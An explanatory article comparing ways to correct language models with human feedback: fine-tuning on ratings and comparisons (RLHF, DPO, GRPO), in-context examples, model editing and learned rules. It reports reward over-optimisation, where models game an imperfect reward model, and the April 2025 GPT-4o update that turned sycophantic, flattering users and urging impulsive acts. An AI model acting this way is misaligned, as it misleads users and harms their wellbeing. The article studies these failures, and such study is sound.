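# Learning from human feedback with and without training: fine-tuning, in-context examples, model editing and learned rules compared

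## Four ways to correct a language model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing and then usually train it further on people's judgements of its answers. After release, customers point out mistakes, employees rewrite drafts and reviewers give low marks. All of these are human feedback, which is anything a person supplies about a model's output, whether a rating, comparison, correction, edit, comment or stated criterion.

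Feedback changes a language model's later behaviour only if developers act on it, which they can do in four main ways. They can turn it into training data, show it to the model as an example in the prompt, directly edit a few of the model's weights to reflect it, or condense it into a rule that the model reads before answering. Advocates of different methods often have different corrections in mind when they argue.

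Take a company whose assistant serves both customers and staff, and four corrections that reach it:

- The refund period used to be 14 days and is now 30. The assistant still answers 14.
- The engineers want short answers. Nobody else has asked for them.
- An expert reviewer scores business proposals for innovativeness, and the assistant's scores keep missing what the reviewer sees.
- The assistant writes database queries and submits them without testing them first.

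The refund period is a fact with one right answer, whereas the preference for short answers applies only to some users. A correction for that preference must therefore also leave everyone else's answers unchanged.

The reviewer's judgement is harder to define. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) examines a close parallel, in which nine experts scored business proposals on six dimensions, including innovativeness. The experts then completed a questionnaire about their background, their criteria and their reasons on sample proposals, which let the researchers compare the experts' stated standards with their actual scores.

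The untested queries are a matter of procedure, because the assistant may be able to test a query and still not do it. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar situation. An agent (a model that acts in several steps, using tools) repairs faulty queries for a single database across 44 tasks, and it can query the database before submitting each repair.

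### What feedback carries

*Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) defines feedback as a function that takes a request and one or more outputs and returns some kind of judgement. In one of its examples, a Portuguese sentence praises Portuguese food, and a system translates it as "The worst food in the world are Portuguese." One person might give the translation a score of 0.7. Another might mark "worst" as a major accuracy error and "are" as a minor fluency error, and a third might correct the sentence. The score is the easiest of these to collect, but it doesn't show which words are wrong. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that a single function is a simplification, because people disagree about the same output.

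A comparison ("B is better than A") shows which answer a person prefers but not by how much. A rating adds the strength of the preference, though people use scales inconsistently. An edit or a rewritten answer gives the model a target to imitate, while a comment describes what is wrong and leaves the reader to work out the fix. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that corrections are more informative than ratings, which are vague, but take more effort to give.

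Some feedback takes no extra effort from the user because it is part of an ordinary reply. A user may praise the answer, rephrase the request, ask for missing detail, or object, with or without giving the right answer. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations turn by turn and found that such feedback made up more than half of users' messages later in a conversation. It needs careful reading, because some of the praise they found was for models that had complied with requests they should have refused.

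*Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) cites the familiar limit that a pass/fail reward, the least informative kind of feedback, conveys at most one bit per attempt. For the database assistant, that bit shows that a query failed but not that a trial run would have caught the error.

The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) analyzes HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which several people compared the same pairs of answers, scored them and wrote comments. One person's choice between two answers carried most of the information needed to predict the majority's choice, and scores and comments added little. That result was nearly guaranteed, since the majority's choice was itself a vote over such individual choices. Comments were much more useful for predicting how strongly a person preferred one answer. They added about 0.89 bits of information beyond the choice itself,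 compared with roughly zero after the analysts shuffled the comments among people. Comparisons may therefore be enough to learn which answer people prefer, but collecting comments is a better way to learn how strongly they prefer it, or why.

In practice, people mix these kinds of feedback. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface in which users can send the agent messages, edit its files directly, change its plan and correct the criteria an automatic checker uses to grade the work. A method may then discard much of this feedback. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) orders training methods by how much they compress feedback, from those that keep a full written critique to those that reduce it to a single number.

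### Weights and context

Cai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt*, treat a language model as a policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward, and means a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. For a language model the action is an answer. The policy

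π_θ(y | x, c)

is the probability that the model gives answer y to request x, when it has context c and weights θ. The weights are the numbers inside the model, usually billions of them, and they persist from one conversation to the next. The context is whatever else the model reads before answering: instructions, documents, earlier messages.

The model does not choose y in one go. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it:

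π_θ(y | x, c) = π_θ(y₁ | x, c) × π_θ(y₂ | x, c, y₁) × π_θ(y₃ | x, c, y₁, y₂) × …

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 make an answer with a probability of 0.36.

Suppose the assistant has written "You can return it within" and now gives "14" a probability of 0.90 and "30" a probability of 0.05. A correction has to change these probabilities. According to Mirtaheri and colleagues, experience can affect the later behaviour of a model of fixed design only through the context or the weights. The company can add a notice about the new refund period to c, which makes "30" likely without changing θ, but the old answer returns if the notice is removed. The company can instead change θ, which makes "30" likely without a notice.

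A developer can also filter finished answers, adjust token probabilities as the model writes, or shift its internal state while it runs. These interventions change neither θ nor c. They act on the system around the policy or on a single run of it, and none of the four ways of using feedback depends on them.

The context has a maximum length in tokens, called the context window. Past cases, documents and instructions all share this limited space, and the model has to use compute to process them again each time it uses them.

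Changing the weights normally means training the model to lower a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. The usual loss for making a model imitate a good answer is −log π_θ(y | x, c), which is about 3.0 when the model gives that answer a probability of 0.05 and about 0.7 when the probability is 0.5. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises or falls as each weight changes. A gradient step shifts every trainable weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and a training run is a long series of these steps.

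Updating billions of weights takes a lot of memory, so many projects keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter. For example, if one layer has a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the adapter can add to it the product of two thin tables, 4,096 by 32 and 32 by 4,096. Training then adjusts about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Mirtaheri and colleagues train adapters with this inner dimension of 32, and Wang and colleagues also use LoRA.

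A gradient step that makes one answer more likely usually changes the probabilities of other answers too. KL divergence measures how much a new policy π differs from an old one, π₀. It is the average of log(π/π₀) over the answers that the new policy gives, and it is zero when the policies are identical. If the old model chose between two phrasings with equal probability and the new one chooses the first 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37. The training objective that Cai and colleagues describe rewards the model for good answers and penalizes it in proportion to its KL divergence from the original. The reward often comes from a second model that predicts human scores.

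A correction made in the context can also be trained into the weights. Cai and colleagues describe training the weights so that the model without a certain prompt diverges as little as possible from the model with the prompt.

### The four routes

Training-based methods turn feedback into a loss or a reward and take many gradient steps. The feedback may be good answers to imitate, scores, or pairs of answers in which a person preferred one. Wang and colleagues get their pairs from ordinary work sessions, matching the agent's first attempt with a condensed version of the work that finally satisfied the user. They argue that weights can encode patterns that people find hard to put into words, which is what the innovativeness reviewer would need. Zou and colleagues say that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) produces more consistent behaviour than prompting but requires more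 data and engineering.

Putting examples in the prompt does not change θ. The company would show the assistant a few proposals with the reviewer's scores, or a failed query with its error message and its repair. This relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt. In one of the simplest versions, Mirtaheri and colleagues add earlier attempts to the prompt in full, with their outcomes, until they reach a token limit, and then either drop the oldest attempts or stop adding new ones.

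Learned rules also go into the context, but first a person or, more often, a language model reads the feedback and writes a general instruction. *Failures Pave the Way* (2023) describes an early version, in which a model with frozen weights answers a stream of questions and summarises its mistakes as rules for later ones. The agents of Wang and colleagues keep a memory for notes, such as a user's preference for simple wording, and a separate library of step-by-step procedures. A rule fixes the generalisation in advance, whereas a model given examples has to generalise again each time it answers. Fixing it in advance can help or hurt, but a person can read the rule and delete it.

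Model editing changes selected weights to alter one fact or behaviour while leaving the rest alone. *DOW-KE* (2026) describes a common method in which the editor first finds the internal signal that would produce the new answer, then solves for a weight change that yields this signal while preserving other stored knowledge as far as possible. The second step is a least-squares problem with an exact formula for its solution, so one calculation replaces many gradient steps.

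Model editing has a reputation for being efficient because an editor can start from a single corrected fact, without a large dataset or a long training run. Even *Knowledge Updating?* (2025), a paper whose subtitle calls for an end to model editing, reports fairly short edit times for several methods. This efficiency is also why people often group editing with the training-free methods, but the grouping is awkward. Editing changes the model's weights, so the change applies in every conversation, and it can spoil unrelated answers just as training can.

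The boundary between model editing and fine-tuning is also unclear. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning, applied to a well-chosen part of the network, beat the leading editing methods and scaled to 100,000 edits. This suggests that "editing" describes a goal, making one narrow change, at least as much as a technique, so it is best treated as a borderline case.

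### Where "training-free" begins

Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) describe *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* as the first systematic review of ways to align a model, or get it to behave as people want, without training it. They define these methods as ones that intervene in the production of an answer instead of modifying the model's parameters (its weights). They sort the methods by when they act relative to decoding, the stage when the model picks tokens: before it, through prompts, examples and input checks; during it, through token probabilities and internal states; and after it, through filters and rewrites. Elsewhere they describe the methods more loosely, as working "without heavily retraining" the model or making "minor adjustments". A small edit to the weights would fit these looser descriptions but not the definition, and the survey's scheme has no category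 for it.

Pan and colleagues list three drawbacks of fine-tuning: it may overwrite what the model already knew; it takes a great deal of data, labour and computing; and it requires access to the weights, which the owners of closed models such as GPT-4 do not give. They acknowledge in a footnote that adapters have considerably reduced the computing needed, but the needs for data and access remain. Access is less of a problem for fine-tuning than this suggests, since some vendors have sold fine-tuning of their closed models as a service. Model editing, however, has to work on the weights directly, so it remains impossible without access to them.

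They also acknowledge that training-free methods slow down each answer, and that these methods generalise poorly to unfamiliar cases because they cannot draw on large amounts of data. The context window also limits prompt length. It was only 4,096 tokens on LLaMA-2-13B, the older model they mention.

The survey concludes from its own small experiment that training-free methods can match or beat fine-tuning. The results support this for interventions during and after decoding, but much less clearly for feedback placed in the context. The experiment tested safety on Llama 2 7B Chat. Under attacks meant to draw out harmful answers, the unmodified model gave a safe response 37.6% of the time and the fine-tuning method 94.6%. A method that adjusts internal states during decoding reached 97.8%, and one that the survey places after decoding reached 98.0%. Putting three examples in the prompt reached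 only 66.6%, though this method refused 15.9% of harmless questions, compared with 54.4% for the fine-tuning method. Because the experiment covered one old model, one fine-tuning method and a task about refusals, it cannot settle how a company should correct its refund period.

### Five tests of a correction

Any of the four methods can produce successful examples, so it matters how success is measured. Research on model editing has the most developed tests. *Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin et al., 2020) proposed measures for comparing ways of correcting a network's mistakes, and the tests developed since then apply just as well to a prompt or a training run.

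First, a correction should work on the case given. Editing papers call this reliability. In the notation of *Transformer-Patcher* (2023), the revised model f′ must return the desired answer on the corrected input: f′(xₑ) = yₑ. For example, the assistant should say 30 days when asked for the refund period.

Generality is whether the correction carries over to every other case it should affect. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) gives the example of a model updated on Mexico's president, which should also answer "Claudia Sheinbaum" when asked in different words who leads the country. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) adds a harder test, called portability, of whether the model can work out the consequences of a correction, and observes that many studies leave it out. An assistant corrected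 on a shop's return window would fail this test if it stated the 30-day limit but turned away a customer who bought a kettle 20 days ago.

Locality is whether a correction leaves the model's other behavior unchanged. Definitions differ slightly. *Transformer-Patcher* requires the model to remain accurate on unrelated inputs, while the 2026 paper counts any changed answer as a violation. If the company also allows 14 days for reporting damaged goods, the correction must not change the model's answer about that deadline.

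Persistence is whether a correction keeps working over time and after later corrections. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) applies edits one after another and requires the earlier ones to keep working. A correction in the context lasts only as long as the text stays there and the model follows it.

People tend to lump together the effort of the person giving feedback, the computing needed to install the correction, and any extra computing on each later answer. A long prompt takes almost no computing to install but adds some every time the model reads it. Training takes much more computing at the start and adds little or none to later answers.

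| Correction | Case given | Should also change | Should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund period | "How long do I have to return this?" | Whether a 20-day-old purchase can go back | The 14-day limit for reporting damage |
| Short answers for engineers | One engineer's question | Other engineers, other topics | Answers to customers and other staff |
| Innovativeness | A proposal the expert has scored | Proposals the expert has not yet seen | Scores for market size; other experts' standards |
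| Untested queries | The query that failed | Other queries and other databases | Tasks with nothing to test |

The tests are easier to apply to some corrections than to others. For the refund period, all of them have clear answers. For the reviewer, even the first is debatable, because Lin and colleagues count a prediction as correct only if it matches the expert's score exactly, but also point out that the same expert may score differently at another time. For the database habit, an evaluator who looks only at the submitted query would pass an assistant that never tested the query but got it right by luck.

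## The case for training on ratings and comparisons

The best-known demonstration of this method is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3, a model that had learned only to continue text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors wrote sample answers for the model to imitate and then ranked answers the model had written. Judges preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Two of the researchers also competed to write the best set of examples to place before each request to GPT-3. The examples improved GPT-3's answers, but judges still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time.

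Much of the case for training is that it stores the contractors' judgements in the weights, so later users benefit without extra computation per answer. A company may even use less computation, because judges preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

Training also pools the judgement of many people. New contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original contractors did. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups and trained models to predict preferences from four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the models could not have done much better.

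InstructGPT also generalized beyond the requests it was trained on. The data was over 96% English, yet the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages, and it could answer questions about computer code, which was rare in the data.

The 71% figure is less relevant to today's choice between training and prompting, because GPT-3 had never learned to follow instructions. Current assistants have, so a good prompt now achieves far more. Training also lowered InstructGPT's results on some standard language tests until the researchers mixed in more of GPT-3's original training text.

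### From comparisons to a reward model

People can't score every answer a model writes during a long training run, so developers train a reward model to predict the scores people would give. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes a request x and an answer y and outputs one number, the reward r(x, y).

Comparisons contain no such numbers, only choices. The Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects the two. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

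P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answers A and B have equal rewards, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 50% of the time. This rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2. The loss for one comparison is −log of the probability that the formula gives to the person's choice. It is about 0.31 if the reward model gives the preferred answer a reward that is higher by 1, and 1.31 if the reward is lower by 1. Gradient steps on this loss move the rewards towards values that make people's choices more probable under the formula.

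Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had each contractor rank between four and nine answers at once, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Because the pairs overlap heavily, the reward model overfitted (memorised its training data) in a single pass when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one request together.

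The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a request would not change any prediction.

The formula also has no term for who is judging. Suppose engineers make up 20% of the people comparing answers and choose the short one 90% of the time, while everyone else chooses it 30% of the time. Together they choose it 42% of the time. A reward model whose input doesn't include the user's role will score the long answer about 0.3 higher for everybody, including engineers. To train in the engineers' preference for short answers, the company has to put the user's role in the context and collect comparisons from both groups.

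### Raising the reward

The next step trains the language model to raise its reward minus a KL penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, normally the model before this stage, and β controls how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from it. The penalty keeps the model's answers close to those on which the reward model is accurate. It also discourages the model from giving the same high-scoring answer to every prompt.

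The best policy under this objective has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. When there are only two possible answers, equally likely at the start and with rewards that differ by 1, the better answer ends up with a probability of 73% if β is 1, 88% if β is 0.5, and more than 99.99% if β is 0.1.

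Solving the formula for the reward makes precise the claim that training can produce any behaviour the weights can express. For any target policy, a reward of β log(π_target/π_ref) makes that policy the best one. But the original model must already give the behaviour some probability, and training still has to find it.

Nobody can calculate Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible text, so developers use reinforcement learning instead. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and gradient steps make the good ones more likely. Telling which answers are good requires a baseline, since a reward of 3 is good for a hard request but poor for an easy one. InstructGPT's training used PPO, an algorithm that trains another model, the critic, to estimate the expected reward as a baseline.

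GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, does without the critic. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes several answers to the same request, and the algorithm compares each answer with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the average is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.87, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. GRPO makes every token of the last answer more likely and every token of the first two less likely. It also clips the update. With a limit of 20%, raising the probability of a token in an above-average answer stops improving the objective once that probability is 20% higher than when the model generated the answers. GRPO also adds a KL penalty directly to the loss.

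GRPO saves a lot of memory by dropping the critic, which is typically as large as the model in training. The drawback is that the model has to generate more answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more answers per request than other methods, and DeepSeek used 64 per question for its mathematics model. GRPO also works outside mathematics. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), using it in general training brought the model closer to human preferences and raised its benchmark scores.

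*DeepSeekMath* reports that reinforcement learning made the model's most common answer correct more often but did not raise the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct. The model had become more reliable at problems it could already solve some of the time, which qualifies the claim that training can instil any behaviour. Reinforcement learning therefore suits the assistant that submits untested queries, provided it sometimes runs a test. If it never does, and all 64 attempts receive the same low reward, every advantage is zero and GRPO has nothing to reinforce.

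### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), follows from the two formulas above.

1. Take the logarithm of the formula for the best policy and solve for the reward: r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).
2. Put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula for a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. Both answer the same request, so both rewards contain the same term β log Z(x). Only the difference between rewards counts, and the term that nobody could calculate cancels.
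3. Replace π* with the model in training, π_θ, and use −log of the resulting probability as the loss.

With σ(z) standing for 1/(1 + e^−z), the result is

loss = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] )

The reward of an answer now measures how much more likely the model makes it than the reference model did. With β at 0.1, a reward difference of 1 requires the odds between the two answers to shift by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Small changes per token can produce a shift this large, since making each token of a 200-token answer about 5% more likely multiplies the probability of the whole answer by roughly that much.

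DPO takes larger steps on pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. In tests on summarization, dialogue and sentiment control, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did as well as PPO or better. A company with a log of paired answers can use DPO to train on them with a procedure close to ordinary fine-tuning.

The loss has a weakness, however, because it depends only on how likely the two answers are relative to each other. If the assistant is trained to prefer "30 days" to "14 days", the loss can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the probability of "14 days" falls further. The probability they lose then goes to answers that nobody has judged.

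### Offline and online training

Offline training uses a fixed set of answers and feedback collected before the run begins. The answers come from people or an earlier model. In online training, the current model writes new answers throughout the run, and each receives new feedback. That feedback usually comes from a reward model, so people needn't be involved once the run has started.

The choice of loss doesn't determine whether training is online or offline. DPO is offline in its original form and GRPO is online, but developers can also apply DPO to fresh answers and GRPO to logged ones.

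By 2024, the simplicity of DPO had raised the question of whether online training was worth the trouble. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training on four public datasets of human comparisons. The researchers first trained a large "golden" preference model to stand in for the human judges and used it to relabel all the comparisons. The offline runs trained a smaller model directly on the relabelled pairs. The online runs used the pairs to train a second preference model, which then judged new answers. Both kinds of run started from the same feedback and used the same loss, which is related to DPO's.

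The researchers measured each model's drift from its starting point by KL divergence, and its quality by how often the golden model preferred its answers to those of a fixed, strong opponent. Online training generally gave better answers for the same drift, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The lead was large for summaries and helpfulness and smaller for the other two. Online training led even though the researchers gave offline training an advantage by trying many settings for it while keeping the online settings fixed.

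Online training won even though it had no extra human feedback, and Tang and colleagues tested several explanations. Most of the gap remained when they saved the answers from the online runs, shuffled them and used them for offline training, so a greater variety of answers does not seem to explain most of it. Pairs of high-quality answers from a finished online model didn't help either, and larger models narrowed the gap only slowly. Offline training made models better at picking the preferred answer of a pair, but the answers they wrote were still worse. It also made them less likely to produce the preferred answers in the dataset, which is the weakness of the loss described above.

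Taking at least one answer in each pair from the model about to be trained helped most. The researchers concluded that offline training does not have to perform worse than online training, since a dataset that someone keeps refreshing is effectively online. They used small models by current standards and did not account for computation, which offline training needs less of.

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) offers a psychological explanation for why fresh answers from the current model can be better for training than logged answers. It draws on prospect theory, which holds that people making decisions under risk overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes and underestimate the chance of ordinary ones. For example, a 20% chance of the top prize might feel like 30%. The paper argues that training serves people best when its answers follow the probabilities people perceive.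 Fresh answers come closer to these than logged answers do. The paper also proves that the clipping in PPO and GRPO is a special case of the same distortion.

If they are right, developers can build the distortion into the loss and still use logged answers. Their remedy replaces the reference model every few steps with the policy from one step earlier, so the reference changes as the model improves. It also limits the ratio of each token's new probability to its reference probability before computing the loss, to between 0.22 and 4.48 in most experiments.

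In instruction-following tests of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, versions trained online beat a common opponent 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as versions trained offline. Two changes to offline training closed this gap for DPO, GRPO and a third method. The modified offline GRPO took about twice as long as ordinary offline GRPO but ran more than six times faster than the online version. In mathematics, a smaller model scored 59.3% on the test, matching online training, while collecting new answers 64 times less often.

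The evidence supports the proposed fix better than the psychological explanation for it. Nobody measured how people perceive a model's probabilities. GPT-4.1 judged the instruction-following, and the mathematics reward checked correctness and format. The curve used in the theory comes from experiments with money. Most of the improvement also came from the moving reference model, which would be a sensible change even without the psychology.

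Liu and colleagues also found that the logged answers have to be reasonably likely under the starting model, which fits Tang and colleagues' earlier finding. A company's logs are therefore good for training the assistant that produced them, but much riskier for training a different one.

### Over-optimisation

The main objection to training on preferences is that a reward model only approximates the judgements of the people it learned from. Past a certain point, raising the score the reward model gives lowers the score those people would give, a problem called over-optimisation.

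Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the purpose, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised answers against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one. The gold score rose at first, then fell while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

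They tried reinforcement learning and also best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-n follows

R(d) = d × (a − b × d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Reinforcement learning follows a similar curve, with log d in place of the last d. The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula to data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

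Gao and colleagues illustrate the likely cause with answer length. If the longer answer is better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. The policy then writes longer and longer answers, until they exceed any length that people compared and the extra length no longer improves them. In their experiments, a KL penalty only stopped this process earlier. It didn't raise the gold score available at a given drift, though they warn that this result may depend on the settings.

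DPO's results also decline with too much optimization, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing this decline in reinforcement learning also fits DPO-type methods. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments leave out a further gap, between how people rate an answer and how good it is. The gold model's labels were right by definition, whereas real people may reward an answer that merely looks good to them.

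### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, especially through flattery and agreement. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. Its later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Ratings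 can favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Their role is unproven, because OpenAI called its assessment early and published no experiment that isolated their effect.

Users' approval also helped the update pass its final checks. The small group who tried it before release seemed to like it, while some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users, and none of its release checks tested specifically for sycophancy. Measuring whether people like a model's answers is a poor way to detect that the model has learned to please them.

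By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the updated model was overly flattering and agreeable. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before every conversation, to reduce much of the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said that such behaviour raises safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky actions.

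The order of events suggests that correcting a model through its context works better, at least in an emergency. OpenAI could rewrite an instruction in an evening, but it couldn't remove the effect of one reward signal from weights already trained on it, so it had to replace the whole model and presumably lost improvements it had wanted to keep.

### What defenders of training reply

Defenders can point out that the problem comes from optimizing an imperfect score, which can also be done without training. Best-of-n sampling changes no weights, yet Gao and colleagues found that the gold score rose and then fell under it too. Reinforcement learning reached a higher gold score than best-of-n sampling before the score declined. A company that tested prompts and kept whichever earned the most thumbs-up ratings could also end up with a model that flatters users, although a bad prompt is easier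 to withdraw.

They can also reply that developers can estimate when to stop. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the true improvement that a given amount of feedback can support. In simplified form it is

gain ≤ s × √(2 × min(K, log(pM)))

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, s is the standard deviation of the true reward and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to any one request. With 10,000 relevant comparisons (pM), the ceiling is about 4.3 standard deviations, and allowing a divergence much above 9.2 adds only risk. Gathering 100 million would raise the ceiling to just 6.1.

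To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-weight reward model label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain closely followed the predicted curve, although a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest reward models. They have not yet tested the formula with human judges or by actually training a policy. The practical advice is still useful. A developer with little feedback should train gently, and one with more can train only slightly further.

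Better reward models also delay the decline. Gao and colleagues found that larger ones delayed it longer, and that more comparisons helped once there were about 2,000. Below that number, the reward models did little better than chance. That threshold comes from one set of experiments, but it suggests that preference training from scratch is a poor way to correct a single fact such as the refund period. Aouad and colleagues cite work showing that the problem shrinks when developers combine several reward models or score uncertain answers low.

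Another remedy is to collect feedback again as the model changes. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total drift into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add b × d × log k to the true score. The calculation assumes that the curve keeps its shape from round to round, and the extra rounds do nothing about random noise in the scores. In *DeepSeekMath*, DeepSeek retrained its reward model on the current policy's answers, mixed with 10% of older data. This improved results significantly, mostly in the first of two rounds. Later researchers have updated reward models with feedback from experts.

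After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI changed how it trains and tests its models but kept training on feedback. In its first account, it promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to refine its training techniques and system prompts. In the second, it added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. It still described thumbs-down ratings as useful, because they usually mean that something went wrong. The ratings don't show what went wrong, so some researchers train on written comments instead.

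## The case for training on written comments and user replies

A reviewer might give a score of 0.8 both to a correct but repetitive answer and to a compact one full of typos. The first answer needs cutting and the second needs proofreading, but a model trained on the scores gets the same signal for both. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a similar example in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* to argue that a single score discards most of what a person said.

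They criticize scores for two other reasons. First, much real feedback is mixed or unsure ("I'm not sure, maybe try again?"), so any number assigned to it is partly arbitrary. Second, scores mean different things in different tasks, because praise is easier to earn on a simple mathematics problem than on a hard programming task. This skews training that combines the two.

A single score also doesn't show where the mistake is. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to critique an answer and list its good and bad phrases. Each token in a good phrase gets a reward of +1, each token in a bad phrase gets −1, and the rest get 0. A version of PPO then trains on these rewards instead of one score for the whole answer. This beat ordinary PPO at summarising, programming and answering questions. But the method depends on the critique model finding the right phrases, and in the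 question-answering data it found only 22% of the tokens that deserved a negative mark.

Text2Grad still converts the words into numbers. Other methods keep the words and rely on a language model to work out what they imply.

### Rewriting the answer and imitating the rewrite

The simplest of these methods has a model rewrite the answer using the comment, then trains on the rewrite. For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues hired annotators to name the most important fault in each of 5,000 machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. A version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions used each comment to write five new summaries and picked the one that best incorporated it. The researchers then trained the original GPT-3 to imitate the chosen summaries.

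Human judges preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time. The figure was 28.9% for a model trained on human-written summaries, even though those summaries were better than the rewrites. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that the rewrites were easier for GPT-3 to imitate. With only 100 comments, however, the trained model did worse than the existing instruction-following version of GPT-3.

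The comments also contributed less than these figures suggest. When the model rewrote its summaries without seeing a comment, judges preferred the new version 59.4% of the time. With the comment this rose to 63.9%, and choosing the best of five rewrites raised it to 69.1%. The comment helped more with fixing the fault the annotator had named. Rewrites fixed that fault 30.8% of the time without the comment and 49.6% with it.

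Comparisons did well against comments in this experiment. A reward model trained on comparisons and used to pick the best of 64 summaries beat every model trained on rewrites alone, though it needed much more computing per summary. Combining the two methods gave a win rate of 50.8% against human-written summaries. This result supports collecting both kinds of feedback but only weakly supports replacing one with the other.

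Imitation also trains the model on every sentence of the rewrite equally. If only one sentence changed in response to the comment, training still raises the probability of all the others.

### Context distillation

Developers can also put a comment in the prompt as an instruction, then train the model's weights so that it behaves the same way without the prompt. Cai and colleagues describe this technique, which is called context distillation.

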